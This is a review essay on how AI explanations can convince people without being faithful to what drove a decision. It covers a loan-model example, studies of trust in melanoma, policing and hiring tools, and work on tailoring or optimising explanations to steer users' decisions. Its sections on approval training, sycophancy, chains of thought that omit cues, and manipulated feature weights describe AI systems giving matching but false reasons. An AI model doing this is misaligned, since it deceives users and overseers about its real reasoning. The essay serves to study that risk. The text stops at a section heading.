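# Explanations that match the user's own reasoning: why people trust them and how AI systems can exploit that trust

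## What separates a convincing explanation from a true one?

AI systems that screen applications, read scans or answer questions often give reasons for their outputs, and people use those reasons to decide how much to trust the outputs. These reasons can convince a reader without accurately describing how the system reached its output. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable, have worried about this problem for about a decade. One form of it arises when the reasons match those the reader already had in mind, because a system that can predict those reasons can give them regardless of how it reached its decision.

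A bank might use a model to screen loan applications. A loan officer notices straight away that an applicant's debts are high for their income. The model rejects the application and gives the debt ratio as the reason. The officer would have said the same and signs off the rejection. But suppose the model would approve the loan if only the applicant's postcode were changed, and would still reject it if only the debts were halved. Then the postcode drove the decision, not the debts. The stated reason wouldn't seem odd to the officer, since credit models do use debt ratio. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists it among the inputs to the models of FICO, the American credit-scoring company.

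In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper on systems that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's answer. A faithful explanation of the loan rejection would report the factor that caused it, the postcode. The debt-ratio explanation is unfaithful but plausible, since a reader finds it sensible. It is also *matching*, meaning that it cites the reasons the user holds or would have given.

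Researchers do not always distinguish matching from plausibility. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears, or how aligned it is with human reasoning. It also observes that researchers measure plausibility both by asking people for ratings and by comparing a model's explanation with one that a person wrote. Separating the two is useful in the loan case because plausibility depends on what a reader is willing to accept, while matching depends on what one particular user already thinks.

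Each of these properties can occur without the other two. An explanation that named the postcode would be faithful, but the officer had not thought of the postcode and may well find it a strange reason to refuse credit. An explanation that cited a short employment history would probably seem plausible to the officer, although the officer had not been thinking about employment and it played no part in the decision. An explanation can also match the officer's reasoning without being plausible, because people have hunches they would not defend. If the officer vaguely distrusts applications that arrive on a Friday, an explanation that cited the day of the week would match that hunch but look absurd to both the officer and an auditor once written down.

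Lending rules in the United States require explanations to be faithful, even if they aren't plausible. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule on credit refusals, a lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender must disclose the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if its connection with creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. A refusal letter that cited the debt ratio would break this rule if the lender had refused for a different reason, however reasonable the letter sounded.

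Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation loses something by simplifying the process it describes, so they prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for its intended use rather than perfectly faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. An explanation can meet this standard without listing every computation. It can also meet it while describing bad reasoning. If a model reasons badly by refusing loans based on postcode, a faithful explanation has to show that.

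*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes the more practical view that reading a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. An officer who believes the debt-ratio explanation will tell the applicant to pay off a credit card and apply again, but the model will reject the second application too.

The officer cannot see any of this in the text of the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. In their view, people who evaluate explanations are measuring plausibility. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with its explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst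 case.

### What a match might tell the user

The officer can conclude from the match that the rejection is right and that the debts caused it. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but either can be wrong when the other is right. If the applicant is a poor risk but the model rejected them for another reason, the rejection is right and the explanation is false. The model may also have relied on the debt ratio but used a record that counts the same loan twice. The explanation is then true, but the rejection may be wrong.

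Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the text it has read. When its answer is correct, it highlights random meaningful words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. People would do better with these highlights than without them, because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers. An explanation can therefore help people judge whether an answer is right even if, like these highlights, it reveals nothing about why the system gave that answer.

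The officer should care about the cause even if the answers are good, partly because people rely on a model for more than accuracy. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) treats trust as the belief that a model will keep to a contract. The contract might be to predict defaults well, or not to discriminate between groups of people. An officer who trusts the model not to judge applicants by their neighbourhood is mistaken, whatever the default rate.

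Jacovi, Miller and colleagues also say that a user gains intrinsic trust, meaning trust that rests on the model's reasoning, only if the user has understood the model's true reasoning *and* that reasoning fits the user's prior idea of how such decisions should be made. The explanation's text fits the loan officer's ideas, but the officer hasn't understood the model's true reasoning. They add that trust is warranted if a change in the model's actual trustworthiness would change it. The officer's trust fails this test because it would stay the same if the bank switched to a worse model that still wrote "debt ratio".

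On this view, a match between the model's explanation and the user's reasoning cannot show that the explanation is faithful, because the match is informative only if the user already knows from another source that the explanation is faithful. That may be slightly too strict. If the model had no way of knowing what the officer thought, its mention of the debt ratio suggests that it has learned something about how lenders assess credit. But this is weak evidence of competence, and it depends on the model not having guessed what the officer wanted to hear.

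The officer and the model agree on both the verdict and the reasons for it. If the model had approved the loan and cited a manageable debt ratio, it would have agreed with the officer about what counts but disagreed about the verdict. If it had rejected the loan and cited the postcode, they would have agreed only on the verdict. People may well like an answer that agrees with theirs whatever reasons come with it, so the officer's extra trust could come from the shared verdict, the shared reasons or both. To test whether matching reasons increase trust, researchers have to hold the verdict fixed and vary the reasons. Sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answers or reasons towards what the user appears to believe or want, can likewise change the verdict or only the justification.

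### The forms explanations take

The simplest explanations to check are feature weights, numbers that show how much each input counted towards the answer. For the loan, the postcode might have a weight of 0.7 and the debt ratio 0.05. Methods such as LIME get these numbers by fitting a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single case. For text, the weights usually appear as highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg treat highlights as claims about which parts of the input mattered. One can test such a claim by deleting the highlighted words and seeing whether the answer changes.

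People can misread an explanation even when its weights are accurate. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates the chain of causes behind a decision from the human-like behaviour that people read into an explanation of it. A loan officer who sees a modest weight on the debt ratio may infer an argument about repayment that played no part in the model's decision.

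Written justifications are produced after the answer, in ordinary prose. In one arrangement that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, a separate component trained on explanations written by people produces the text. It learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing guarantees that its text reflects how the decision was made. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can write their own justifications. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that these reflect the cause of the answer much better, since a model generates the justification by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process.

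A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a right triangle whose legs measure 5 and 12 cm. When a user asks for the perimeter, a model typically works out the third side as 13 cm, then adds the three lengths to get 30 cm. Because this text comes before the answer, it can influence the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards. But it can also omit something that influenced the answer. If the question includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where the number came from. The false line is a cue, a piece of input that researchers can add or remove to measure its effect on the answer. Researchers have since counted how often models fail to mention such cues.

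Users of commercial products mostly do not see the chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, no setting returns the raw text. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 omit it unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning from developers and offers a summary on request. The "thought summaries" in Google's *Gemini thinking* are likewise condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. The real cause of an answer may therefore be missing from a summary either because the chain of thought omitted it or because the summary did.

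Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect measures to assess whether these forms of explanation are faithful to it. The measures rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on highlights, written explanations and chains of thought, treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

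### Training on approval

Developers shape language models partly through approval training, meaning any training that rewards outputs that people, or a model imitating people, rate highly. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) outlines the usual process. People rate or compare the model's responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements in place of human judges. They then adjust the original model to write responses that the reward model scores more highly. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the original model directly towards the responses that won the comparisons.

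In the loan example, the model has written two explanations of the same rejection, one naming the postcode and the other the debt ratio. A rater who thinks about credit as the loan officer does will probably prefer the one citing the debt ratio. The rater can judge only the text, as Ferreira and colleagues note, and the reward model also scores only the text. Training then makes debt-ratio explanations somewhat more likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the model rely less on postcodes.

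Before today's chatbots, Lipton warned that people who optimise explanations to satisfy subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce misleading but plausible ones, and asked how anyone could prove an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, addressed matching more directly. Herman distinguished descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. Herman argued that when the user's own picture of the problem is faulty, human evaluation can reward an explanation for resembling that picture even as the explanation becomes less faithful to the model.

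Herman also wrote down a quantity that captures the mismatch, for explanations that take the form of a small model with predictions of its own:

$$C_{user} \sum_i \left(y_{user}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)\right)^2$$

Here $y_{user}(x_i)$ is the outcome the user expects for case $x_i$, and $\hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)$ is the outcome the explanation predicts. $C_{user}$, between 0 and 1, is how much users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Reducing the sum moves the explanation closer to the user's expectations, and this effect is stronger when the user is more confident. The sum does not include the underlying model's outputs. Herman proposed adding such terms explicitly to the objective that designers optimise, so that they could control the trade-off between faithfulness and appeal. The fear is that approval training introduces something like this term without anyone having written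 it down.

If users reward explanations that match their own reasoning, training may teach models to give such explanations regardless of what drove the decision. This would be reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. It requires that people reward the match, that models give reasons other than the real ones, and that the reward causes them to do so. Evidence for the first two claims doesn't establish the third. A model explaining a loan denial might cite the debt ratio because it learned from human text, where lenders tend to cite debts when they turn people down, even if it was never trained on user approval.

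## Do people trust an explanation more when it matches their own reasoning?

The most direct test is *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), which compared clinicians' reasons for a diagnosis with an AI system's reasons for the same diagnosis. Clinicians trusted the system more when the reasons overlapped, but the effect was very small. Other studies that seem to support the same idea mostly test whether people trust an AI system that agrees with their conclusion, rather than one that shares their reasoning.

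### The melanoma study

Chanda and colleagues wanted the system to explain a diagnosis as a dermatologist would. It classifies close-up photographs of skin as showing either a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. It checks each photograph for characteristics on a fixed list, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the lesion. If it detects at least two characteristics of melanoma, it diagnoses melanoma. Its explanation names the characteristics and outlines them on the image. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images to train the system, and the training pushed it to rely on the regions they had marked.

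Of the 116 clinicians who finished the study, 109 took part in all three rounds. They saw the same lesions each time, with at least two weeks between rounds. In the first round, they diagnosed 15 photographs without AI support and chose, from the system's own list, the characteristics that justified each diagnosis. In the second round they saw the system's diagnosis alone, and in the third they saw it with an explanation. In both the second and third rounds, they rated their trust in the AI's decision from 1 to 10. The clinicians recorded their reasons weeks before they saw the system's, so they could not have copied its explanations.

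The researchers measured overlap with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no shared characteristics to 1 for identical lists:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{characteristics on both lists}}{\text{clinician's characteristics} + \text{system's characteristics}}$$

If a clinician chose two characteristics and the system detected three, with one in common, the overlap would be 2/5, or 0.4. The average across all cases was 0.27. Two clinicians who looked at the same image overlapped about as much, at 0.28, so even experts often cite different characteristics for the same lesion.

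Clinicians' trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed with the system on the diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. To keep this difference from distorting the result, Chanda and colleagues measured the correlation between overlap and trust only in the 871 cases where both gave the same diagnosis. The correlation was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.15.

That correlation is close to zero. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in trust (strictly, in its rank order) that goes along with overlap, which here is under 1%. Knowing how well the reasons matched would hardly help anyone guess how much a clinician trusted the diagnosis. The interval may also be too narrow, because the 871 ratings are not independent of one another. The study used only 196 different images, and each clinician rated several of them.

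As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with the trust ratings from the second round, when the clinicians had not seen any explanations. If overlap mattered because people could see it, the correlation should disappear in this round, and it did. The correlation was −0.05, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.01.

The two diagnoses gave opposite results. When both parties diagnosed melanoma the correlation was 0.23, which is still modest but well above the overall figure. When both diagnosed a nevus it was −0.10, so clinicians trusted the system slightly *less* when its reasons were closer to theirs. (The paper gives the number of melanoma cases as 366 in one place and 567 in another. Only 366 fits the total.)

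Chanda and colleagues suspect that the difference came from one item on the list, "melanoma simulator", a label for a harmless mole that resembles a melanoma. It was the system's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus. One annotator had chosen it for most of the nevus images, and many of the clinicians in the study did not agree with it. This could explain why the positive relationship vanished for nevi, but it is less clear why the relationship would turn negative. The researchers also came up with the explanation after seeing the result. The melanoma figure is the best evidence that matching reasons are associated with greater trust, but it comes from half of a single study, and the other half suggests the opposite.

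### Agreement with the verdict

Police officers also trust advice that fits what they already think. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to help seal off the area, and a mock AI system that predicted escape routes recommended one of two locations.

The researchers had interviewed police beforehand to find out which location officers would favour. Cash-machine robbers nearly always escape by motorway in fast cars, the officers said, so a location near the motorway fitted their judgement and the alternative did not. Some recommendations came with a short explanation. The officers then rated how far they trusted the recommendation, from 1 to 7. These are the averages over 294 responses:

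| Recommended location | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against the officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with the officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

The match between the recommendations and the officers' own judgement had a statistically significant effect on trust, but the explanations did not. Officers who gave higher trust ratings were also more likely to go where the system recommended. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow recommendations that confirm their judgement, but their analysis links the two indirectly, through trust.

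Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, report a similar pattern among mental health professionals and psychology students. Participants received patient assessments and triage recommendations from a mock AI system. They trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these agreed with their own initial diagnosis. Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgement.

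These experiments varied the AI's verdict, so they don't show that matching reasons build trust. In the police experiment, officers who saw no explanation still trusted the favoured location about half a point more. The AI's reasons cannot have caused that gap, because those officers didn't know them.

The police experiment includes a small test of a matching explanation. For the location near the motorway, the explanation was that robbers often flee by motorway, which is what officers had told the researchers. Across the three scenarios, explaining a favoured recommendation barely changed trust (5.25 compared with 5.26). This is weak evidence against an effect, because the two groups gave only 132 responses in total, too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the melanoma study. The experiment also had no condition in which the system recommended the favoured location for a reason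 that no officer would have given.

Trusting a system more when it agrees with you can be reasonable. If an officer is usually right about escape routes, a recommendation that agrees with the officer is more likely to be right than one that doesn't. But agreement is misleading when both are wrong. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. The experts' answers were closer to the advice when it mirrored their own flawed estimates. They apparently took the AI's wrong advice as confirmation that their estimates were right.

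### Why a match might affect people

An officer who receives advice without reasons may assume that the system's reasons match their own. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people do this with AI in general. In their theory, people start by expecting the system to judge as they would, then compare any explanation they see with the one they would have given.

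The theory covers saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classification. Suppose that a person has to guess which label $c$ an AI system gave to an image $x$, and sees its saliency map $e$. Up to a constant that makes the probabilities add to 1, the theory says:

$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto P(c \mid x)\, \exp\left[-\lambda\left(1 - \text{sim}(e, e_c)\right)\right]$$

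The term $P(c \mid x)$ is the person's guess before seeing the map, and $e_c$ is the map they would have drawn to justify label $c$. The similarity between that map and the one shown, $\text{sim}$, runs from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply belief falls as similarity drops. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the system chose "toaster" and a 30% chance that it chose "quill". The map they see has a similarity of 0.8 to the one they would draw for a quill, but only 0.2 to the one for a toaster. If $\lambda$ is 3, their belief in "quill" rises from 30% to about 72%.

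To test the theory, Yang and colleagues asked one set of participants to mark the regions of 89 images that mattered for a given label. Other participants predicted which of two labels an image classifier had chosen; 41 did this without saliency maps and 46 with them. The classifier had been wrong on 59 of the images. Participants without maps predicted that it would choose the correct label 73% of the time, which is consistent with expecting it to classify images as they would. Participants with maps were better at recognising its mistakes. Image by image, the theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with participants' answers. Some of that fit comes from the initial guesses built into the formula, but the full theory also did better than a version that used only those guesses.

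This is good evidence that people *can* interpret an explanation by comparing it with their own, but the study did not measure trust. The task also encouraged the comparison, because the map was the only clue to what the classifier had done. The comparison was useful because a strange map often meant that the classifier had made a mistake. The maps were based on the classifier's behaviour, not on what a viewer wanted to see.

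People can also read their own reasoning into an explanation that doesn't state any. Chanda and colleagues describe a saliency map that highlights the lower left of a lesion. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the system relied on it, but the map shows only where the system was sensitive, not why. The same region might contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark that happened to appear with melanoma in the training images. For this reason, their system names the lesion's characteristics as well as outlining them.

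#### Confirmation bias

People may also take in explanations selectively. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested this in *Expl(AI)ned*, with two experiments on how explanations change people's beliefs about the world.

The second of these is easier to interpret. In it, 153 property experts estimated how much certain features, such as a balcony or the local share of Green voters, add to or subtract from the price of a German flat. Some of the experts then priced flats with an AI system that showed how many euros each feature had contributed to its prediction. Afterwards, all 153 experts gave their estimates again. An explanation counted as confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's belief, for example if the expert believed a balcony raised the price and the explanation showed a positive contribution from the balcony.

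The experts' beliefs moved about 50% more strongly towards explanations that confirmed them than towards those that conflicted with them. The difference came mainly from beliefs the experts held with high confidence. For those, each euro in the explanation was associated with a shift of about 0.45 euros in the expert's later belief if the explanation confirmed the earlier belief, and about 0.15 euros if it conflicted with it. For beliefs held with low confidence, the difference was not statistically significant.

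Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias because they think a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched their own view. But an expert who doesn't know how good the system is could reasonably discount a claim that balconies *lower* prices, taking it as a sign that the system is poor. Whether or not the asymmetry is rational, it gives an explanation more influence on people who already partly agree with it.

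The first experiment shows how this can go wrong. It asked 607 laypeople to decide whether to invest money with borrowers, based on ten personal traits. The participants already tended to avoid very competitive borrowers. Some saw only an AI system's predictions, while others also saw how much each trait had contributed. These explanations confirmed the participants' suspicion by showing that competitiveness counted strongly against a borrower, but they also showed that agreeableness, the trait participants had relied on most, hardly mattered. Participants gave agreeableness less weight only while the explanations were on the screen, but they continued to give competitiveness extra weight after the explanations were gone.

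In some cases the system predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay anyway, because other traits outweighed the competitiveness. Participants who saw the explanations overruled this prediction 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction, and they made worse decisions as a result. Many of them followed the reason that matched their own thinking over the system's prediction. A matching reason may therefore just make people more confident in their own judgment, without making them trust the system that gives it.

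#### Violated expectations

Perhaps people notice only when something seems wrong. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with the help of an algorithm's suitability scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were far too low. Half the participants also saw a chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, affected each score. After each applicant, participants said how much they trusted the algorithm and whether it had "returned a value that I expected".

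Participants found the inaccurate scores less expected and trusted the algorithm less after seeing them. Once the researchers controlled for expectations, accuracy had no remaining effect on trust. This is consistent with the idea that surprise is what lowers trust, but doesn't establish it. Participants answered the questions about expectations and trust at the same time, so someone who distrusted a score for any reason might also have called it unexpected. The researchers also decided to use expectations to explain the effect only while writing up the study. Their registered plan had used the algorithm's perceived competence instead.

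The question about expectations concerned only the score, not the reasons for it. The charts come closer to testing reasons, and their results fit poorly with the theory that people compare explanations with their own. When a score was too low, the chart was skewed as well. For example, one chart counted an applicant's fluent English and above-average grades against them. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV should have found it odd and moved further away from the score. Instead, participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that having an explanation at all may have been more persuasive than what it contained.

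The two results may be compatible. Participants in the saliency-map study had to use the explanation to answer the question, whereas someone rating a job applicant can glance at a chart and assume the algorithm's output has a sound basis without studying the chart. If so, a match matters mostly when people have a reason to read the explanation closely. The dermatologists may have had one, since they knew the list of characteristics and could check each outlined region by eye.

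### What clinicians say

Clinicians say they care whether a tool matches their own reasoning. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024. Most had used decision-support tools, but not ones that ran on AI. When asked what would affect their trust in a tool that warns of a patient's decline, they named its alignment with their own reasoning, along with its accuracy, reliability and fit with their work.

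This is self-report from 14 people about tools they mostly hadn't used, and people are not always good judges of what sways them. In the same interviews, the researchers showed the clinicians correct alerts with explanations from two different methods. For one patient, the first method listed the vital sign that had set off the alarm as the main factor, while the second method didn't list it at all. The first explanation was presumably closer to the clinicians' own thinking, but Rahman and colleagues report that such discrepancies did not much concern them as long as the alerts were accurate. The clinicians also expected explanations to matter less as they got used to a tool and learned whether it was useful.

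### What the correlation leaves open

Of these studies, only the melanoma study measured people's own reasons, compared them with the system's, and looked at trust while the verdict stayed the same. Even there, the match may not be what raised trust, because some lesions are clearer than others. If a melanoma has an obvious grey pattern, the clinician and the system are both likely to identify it, so their reasons will overlap. The clinician may also trust the diagnosis more because the case is easy.

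Overlap did not correlate with trust in the second round, when clinicians saw the diagnosis without an explanation. It should have if clear lesions raised trust in the diagnosis by themselves, so this result rules out the simplest version of this story. However, Chanda and colleagues report the result only for both diagnoses combined, so we can infer little from it about the stronger correlation for melanoma.

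Clear cases could also raise trust by making the explanation more convincing. An outline around an obvious grey pattern would probably convince most dermatologists, including one who had listed something else in the first round. Trust would rise because the explanation was plausible, and overlap would rise because people list obvious features. This would produce a correlation between trust and overlap in the third round but not in the second, as the study found.

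Differences between clinicians could do the same. The researchers note that clinicians who know this way of describing lesions benefit more from the explanations. These clinicians might choose characteristics more like the system's and also find its explanations easier to trust, even if they never noticed the match.

Comparing clinicians who looked at the same lesion would address the first problem, since they all saw the same explanation and only its match with their own reasoning differed. It would not address the second, for which researchers have to randomly assign clinicians to see either their own reasons for a diagnosis or different ones.

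## What happens when the match is produced on purpose?

Several research teams have built systems that fit their explanations to the person reading them. Experiments with these systems can show whether matching reasons change what people do, which the melanoma study's weak correlation could not. However, a match that the system arranged gives the user weaker evidence than one that arose by itself.

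### How much a match is worth

Suppose an AI adviser with no information about a user's views gives them 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. (The numbers here are invented.) When the adviser is right, its reasons match the user's 60% of the time, because both are based on the same facts. When it is wrong, they match only 20% of the time. That makes 42 matches among the right recommendations and 6 among the wrong ones. Since 42 of the 48 matches come with a right recommendation, a user who sees a match can sensibly raise their confidence from 70% to 87.5%.

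Now suppose the adviser learns to predict the user's reasons and gives them regardless of what drove the recommendation. Its reasons match the user's 90% of the time, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Out of 100 recommendations, 63 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones come with a match. A recommendation with a match is therefore right 70% of the time, the same as recommendations overall, so the user learns nothing from the match about whether the recommendation is right.

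If the adviser tailors only half its explanations, the match keeps some of its value:

| Explanations tailored | Match when right | Match when wrong | Chance of being right after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Half | 75% | 55% | about 76% |
| All | 90% | 90% | 70% |

A match is better evidence that a recommendation is right the more often matches occur with right recommendations than with wrong ones. Without tailoring, a match is three times as likely when the recommendation is right as when it is wrong. With full tailoring, it is equally likely in both cases, so users can't use it to judge whether the recommendation is right.

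Tailoring does harm when users don't know about it and go on treating each match as a sign that the adviser is 87.5% likely to be right. The first adviser gave wrong advice with a reassuring match in 6 cases out of 100. The adviser that tailors every explanation did so in 27, although its advice is no worse.

Even under full tailoring, a match would keep some value if matching reasons were harder to find for wrong recommendations than for right ones. If the adviser could produce a match for 90% of its right recommendations but only 60% of its wrong ones, the chance of being right after a match would be about 78%. But the same reasons can often support different verdicts. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an online study of everyday dilemmas, used three AI advisers built from each participant's own values. One matched the reasons behind the decision those values favoured, but recommended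 a different one.

Shared errors weaken the evidence even if nobody tailors the explanations. A credit model that learned from a bank's past decisions may have the same blind spots as the bank's loan officers, so it will sometimes be wrong for the same reasons they would have given. If the untailored adviser's reasons matched the user's in 50% of wrong cases instead of 20%, the chance of being right after a match would fall from 87.5% to about 74%. If they matched more often in wrong cases than in right ones, a match should make the user *less* confident.

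### Moving an explanation towards the user

Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, kept an AI system's predictions fixed and changed only the reasons people saw. Their 167 participants worked on three prediction tasks, which the researchers chose as objective (whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year), high-stakes (whether a defendant will reoffend within two years) and subjective (whether someone would want another date with a person they have met).

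Participants first made decisions without AI. From these, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each criterion. In the main phase, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction and explanation, and then made a final decision. The explanation highlighted certain criteria, using weights that Yang, Kagawa and Baba mixed as follows:

$$v(a) = a \times v_{user} + (1 - a) \times v_{AI}$$

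Here $v_{AI}$ holds the weights from the AI's own criteria and $v_{user}$ the weights estimated for the participant. The setting $a$ took the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In an invented example, the AI's weights are 0.6 for hours worked and 0.2 for education, and the participant's are 0.2 for hours worked and 0.6 for education. When $a$ is 0.75, the explanation gives education a weight of 0.5 and hours worked a weight of 0.3. Education looks like the main reason for the prediction, although the AI relied mostly on hours worked. When $a$ is 1, participants see their own criteria presented as the AI's.

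The main phase had 50 trials, ten at each setting in random order, and participants did not know about the adjustment. The researchers compared each adjusted setting with the unadjusted explanations. Random assignment avoids the main problems with the melanoma study, because easy cases or unusually trusting participants cannot account for a difference between settings.

In both the income and dating tasks, participants agreed with the AI significantly more often when $a$ was 0.75 or higher. In the dating task, agreement also rose at 0.25. The effect may be less surprising in the dating task, where much depends on taste, than in the income task, which has a correct answer. The AI's income prediction was no more likely to be correct when the explanation resembled the participant's own reasoning.

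People who are worse at a task than an AI will do better by agreeing with it more often. But the adjustment did not depend on whether a prediction was right, so it was closer to the adviser that tailors everything than to the one whose matches are informative. Any gain in accuracy would have come from participants deferring more in general, not from spotting the AI's mistakes better.

In the recidivism task, the adjustment had no significant effect on agreement, but participants reported more trust and satisfaction, most clearly when $a$ was at least 0.75. Yang, Kagawa and Baba suggest that people remained cautious in their decisions because the stakes were high, but they also see a risk of over-reliance that users don't notice. A developer who looked only at satisfaction ratings would have judged the tailored explanations to be better, even though they didn't improve decisions and described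 the AI less accurately.

The researchers also looked at differences between individuals. According to their summary, alignment made participants "more uniformly susceptible". This suggests that people who respond differently to ordinary explanations respond more alike to tailored ones, which is worrying for anyone who hopes that sceptical users will act as a check on the others.

The experiment is good evidence that changing the reasons an AI gives can change people's decisions even when its verdict stays the same, but weaker evidence that the *personal* match is responsible. Moving the weights towards one participant's criteria may also move them towards criteria that most people find sensible. An AI may rely on odd combinations of features, and removing some of these from the explanation would make it more plausible to anybody. Showing some participants explanations adjusted towards another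 person's criteria would help separate the two effects.

### Whether people would accept it

After the main phase, the researchers told participants about the adjustment and asked what they thought of it. For high-stakes decisions, 71.8% of participants disagreed with adjusting explanations this way. Participants were more willing to accept it for subjective, lower-stakes decisions.

Participants expected disclosure even in the tasks where they found adjustment more acceptable. In the high-stakes setting, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% said it should be mandatory. Yang, Kagawa and Baba conclude that a company cannot justify hiding the practice by saying that users accept it. They add that acceptance doesn't make the practice safe, because people may stop thinking critically about advice that suits them.

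Whether disclosure would protect anyone is less clear. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) examined a conversational AI that personalised its advice on a financial decision while arguing for a ranking of the options unrelated to the participant's own. Among other techniques, the AI made selective comparisons and framed the criteria to favour its ranking. The paper argues that a generic notice that a response is personalised is too vague, and that an interface should instead show which outcome the AI is promoting, whose objective that outcome serves, which personal details the AI used, and which criteria those details led it to emphasise.

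A general notice that the invented adviser tailors half its explanations would let users lower their confidence after a match from 87.5% to 76%, but they still couldn't tell which matches were genuine. *Annie, Are You Okay?* proposes showing users an unpersonalised comparison alongside the personalised case before they start, so that they learn how the same evidence can support different rankings. For a loan decision, showing the officer the untailored explanation each time would help more, because the officer could see that the tailored one left out the postcode. This works only if the untailored explanation is faithful.

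### Explanations fitted to a model of the user

Yang, Kagawa and Baba designed explanations to match users' reasoning, then measured the effect of the match on decisions. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) targeted decisions directly, without trying to create a match first. They trained a model to predict how people respond to explanations, then searched for the explanation most likely to produce the response they wanted.

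In two of the tasks, people predicted income or reoffending from a personal profile, and in the other two they judged whether a short text was biased or toxic. To collect training data, the researchers had 272 people make 15 decisions each with AI recommendations and explanations. The explanations were feature weights from LIME or from SHAP, another common method, and for some participants the researchers randomly hid or amplified some of the weights. A small neural network then learned to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was correct 65% of the time for biased texts and up to 79% of the time for reoffending.

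With this behaviour model, Li and Yin looked for a set of weights $e'$ that solved the following problem:

$$\min_{e'} \; \mathcal{L}\left(H(x, y^m, e'),\, \hat{y}^h\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{sign}\left(\sum_i e'_i\right) = \text{sign}(y^m)$$

$H$ is the behaviour model's prediction of what a person will decide when shown case $x$, the AI's recommendation $y^m$ and the weights $e'$. The target decision is $\hat{y}^h$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction is from the target. The condition on the right requires the weights to add up to a total that supports the AI's recommendation, which keeps the explanation superficially consistent. In practice the researchers imposed this condition as a penalty, not as a strict rule.

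The search started from random weights and adjusted them step by step. It had no access to the AI model, only to the model's recommendation, which the explanation had to appear to support. The explanation therefore could not reliably show which features the model had used.

#### Pushing people towards unfair decisions

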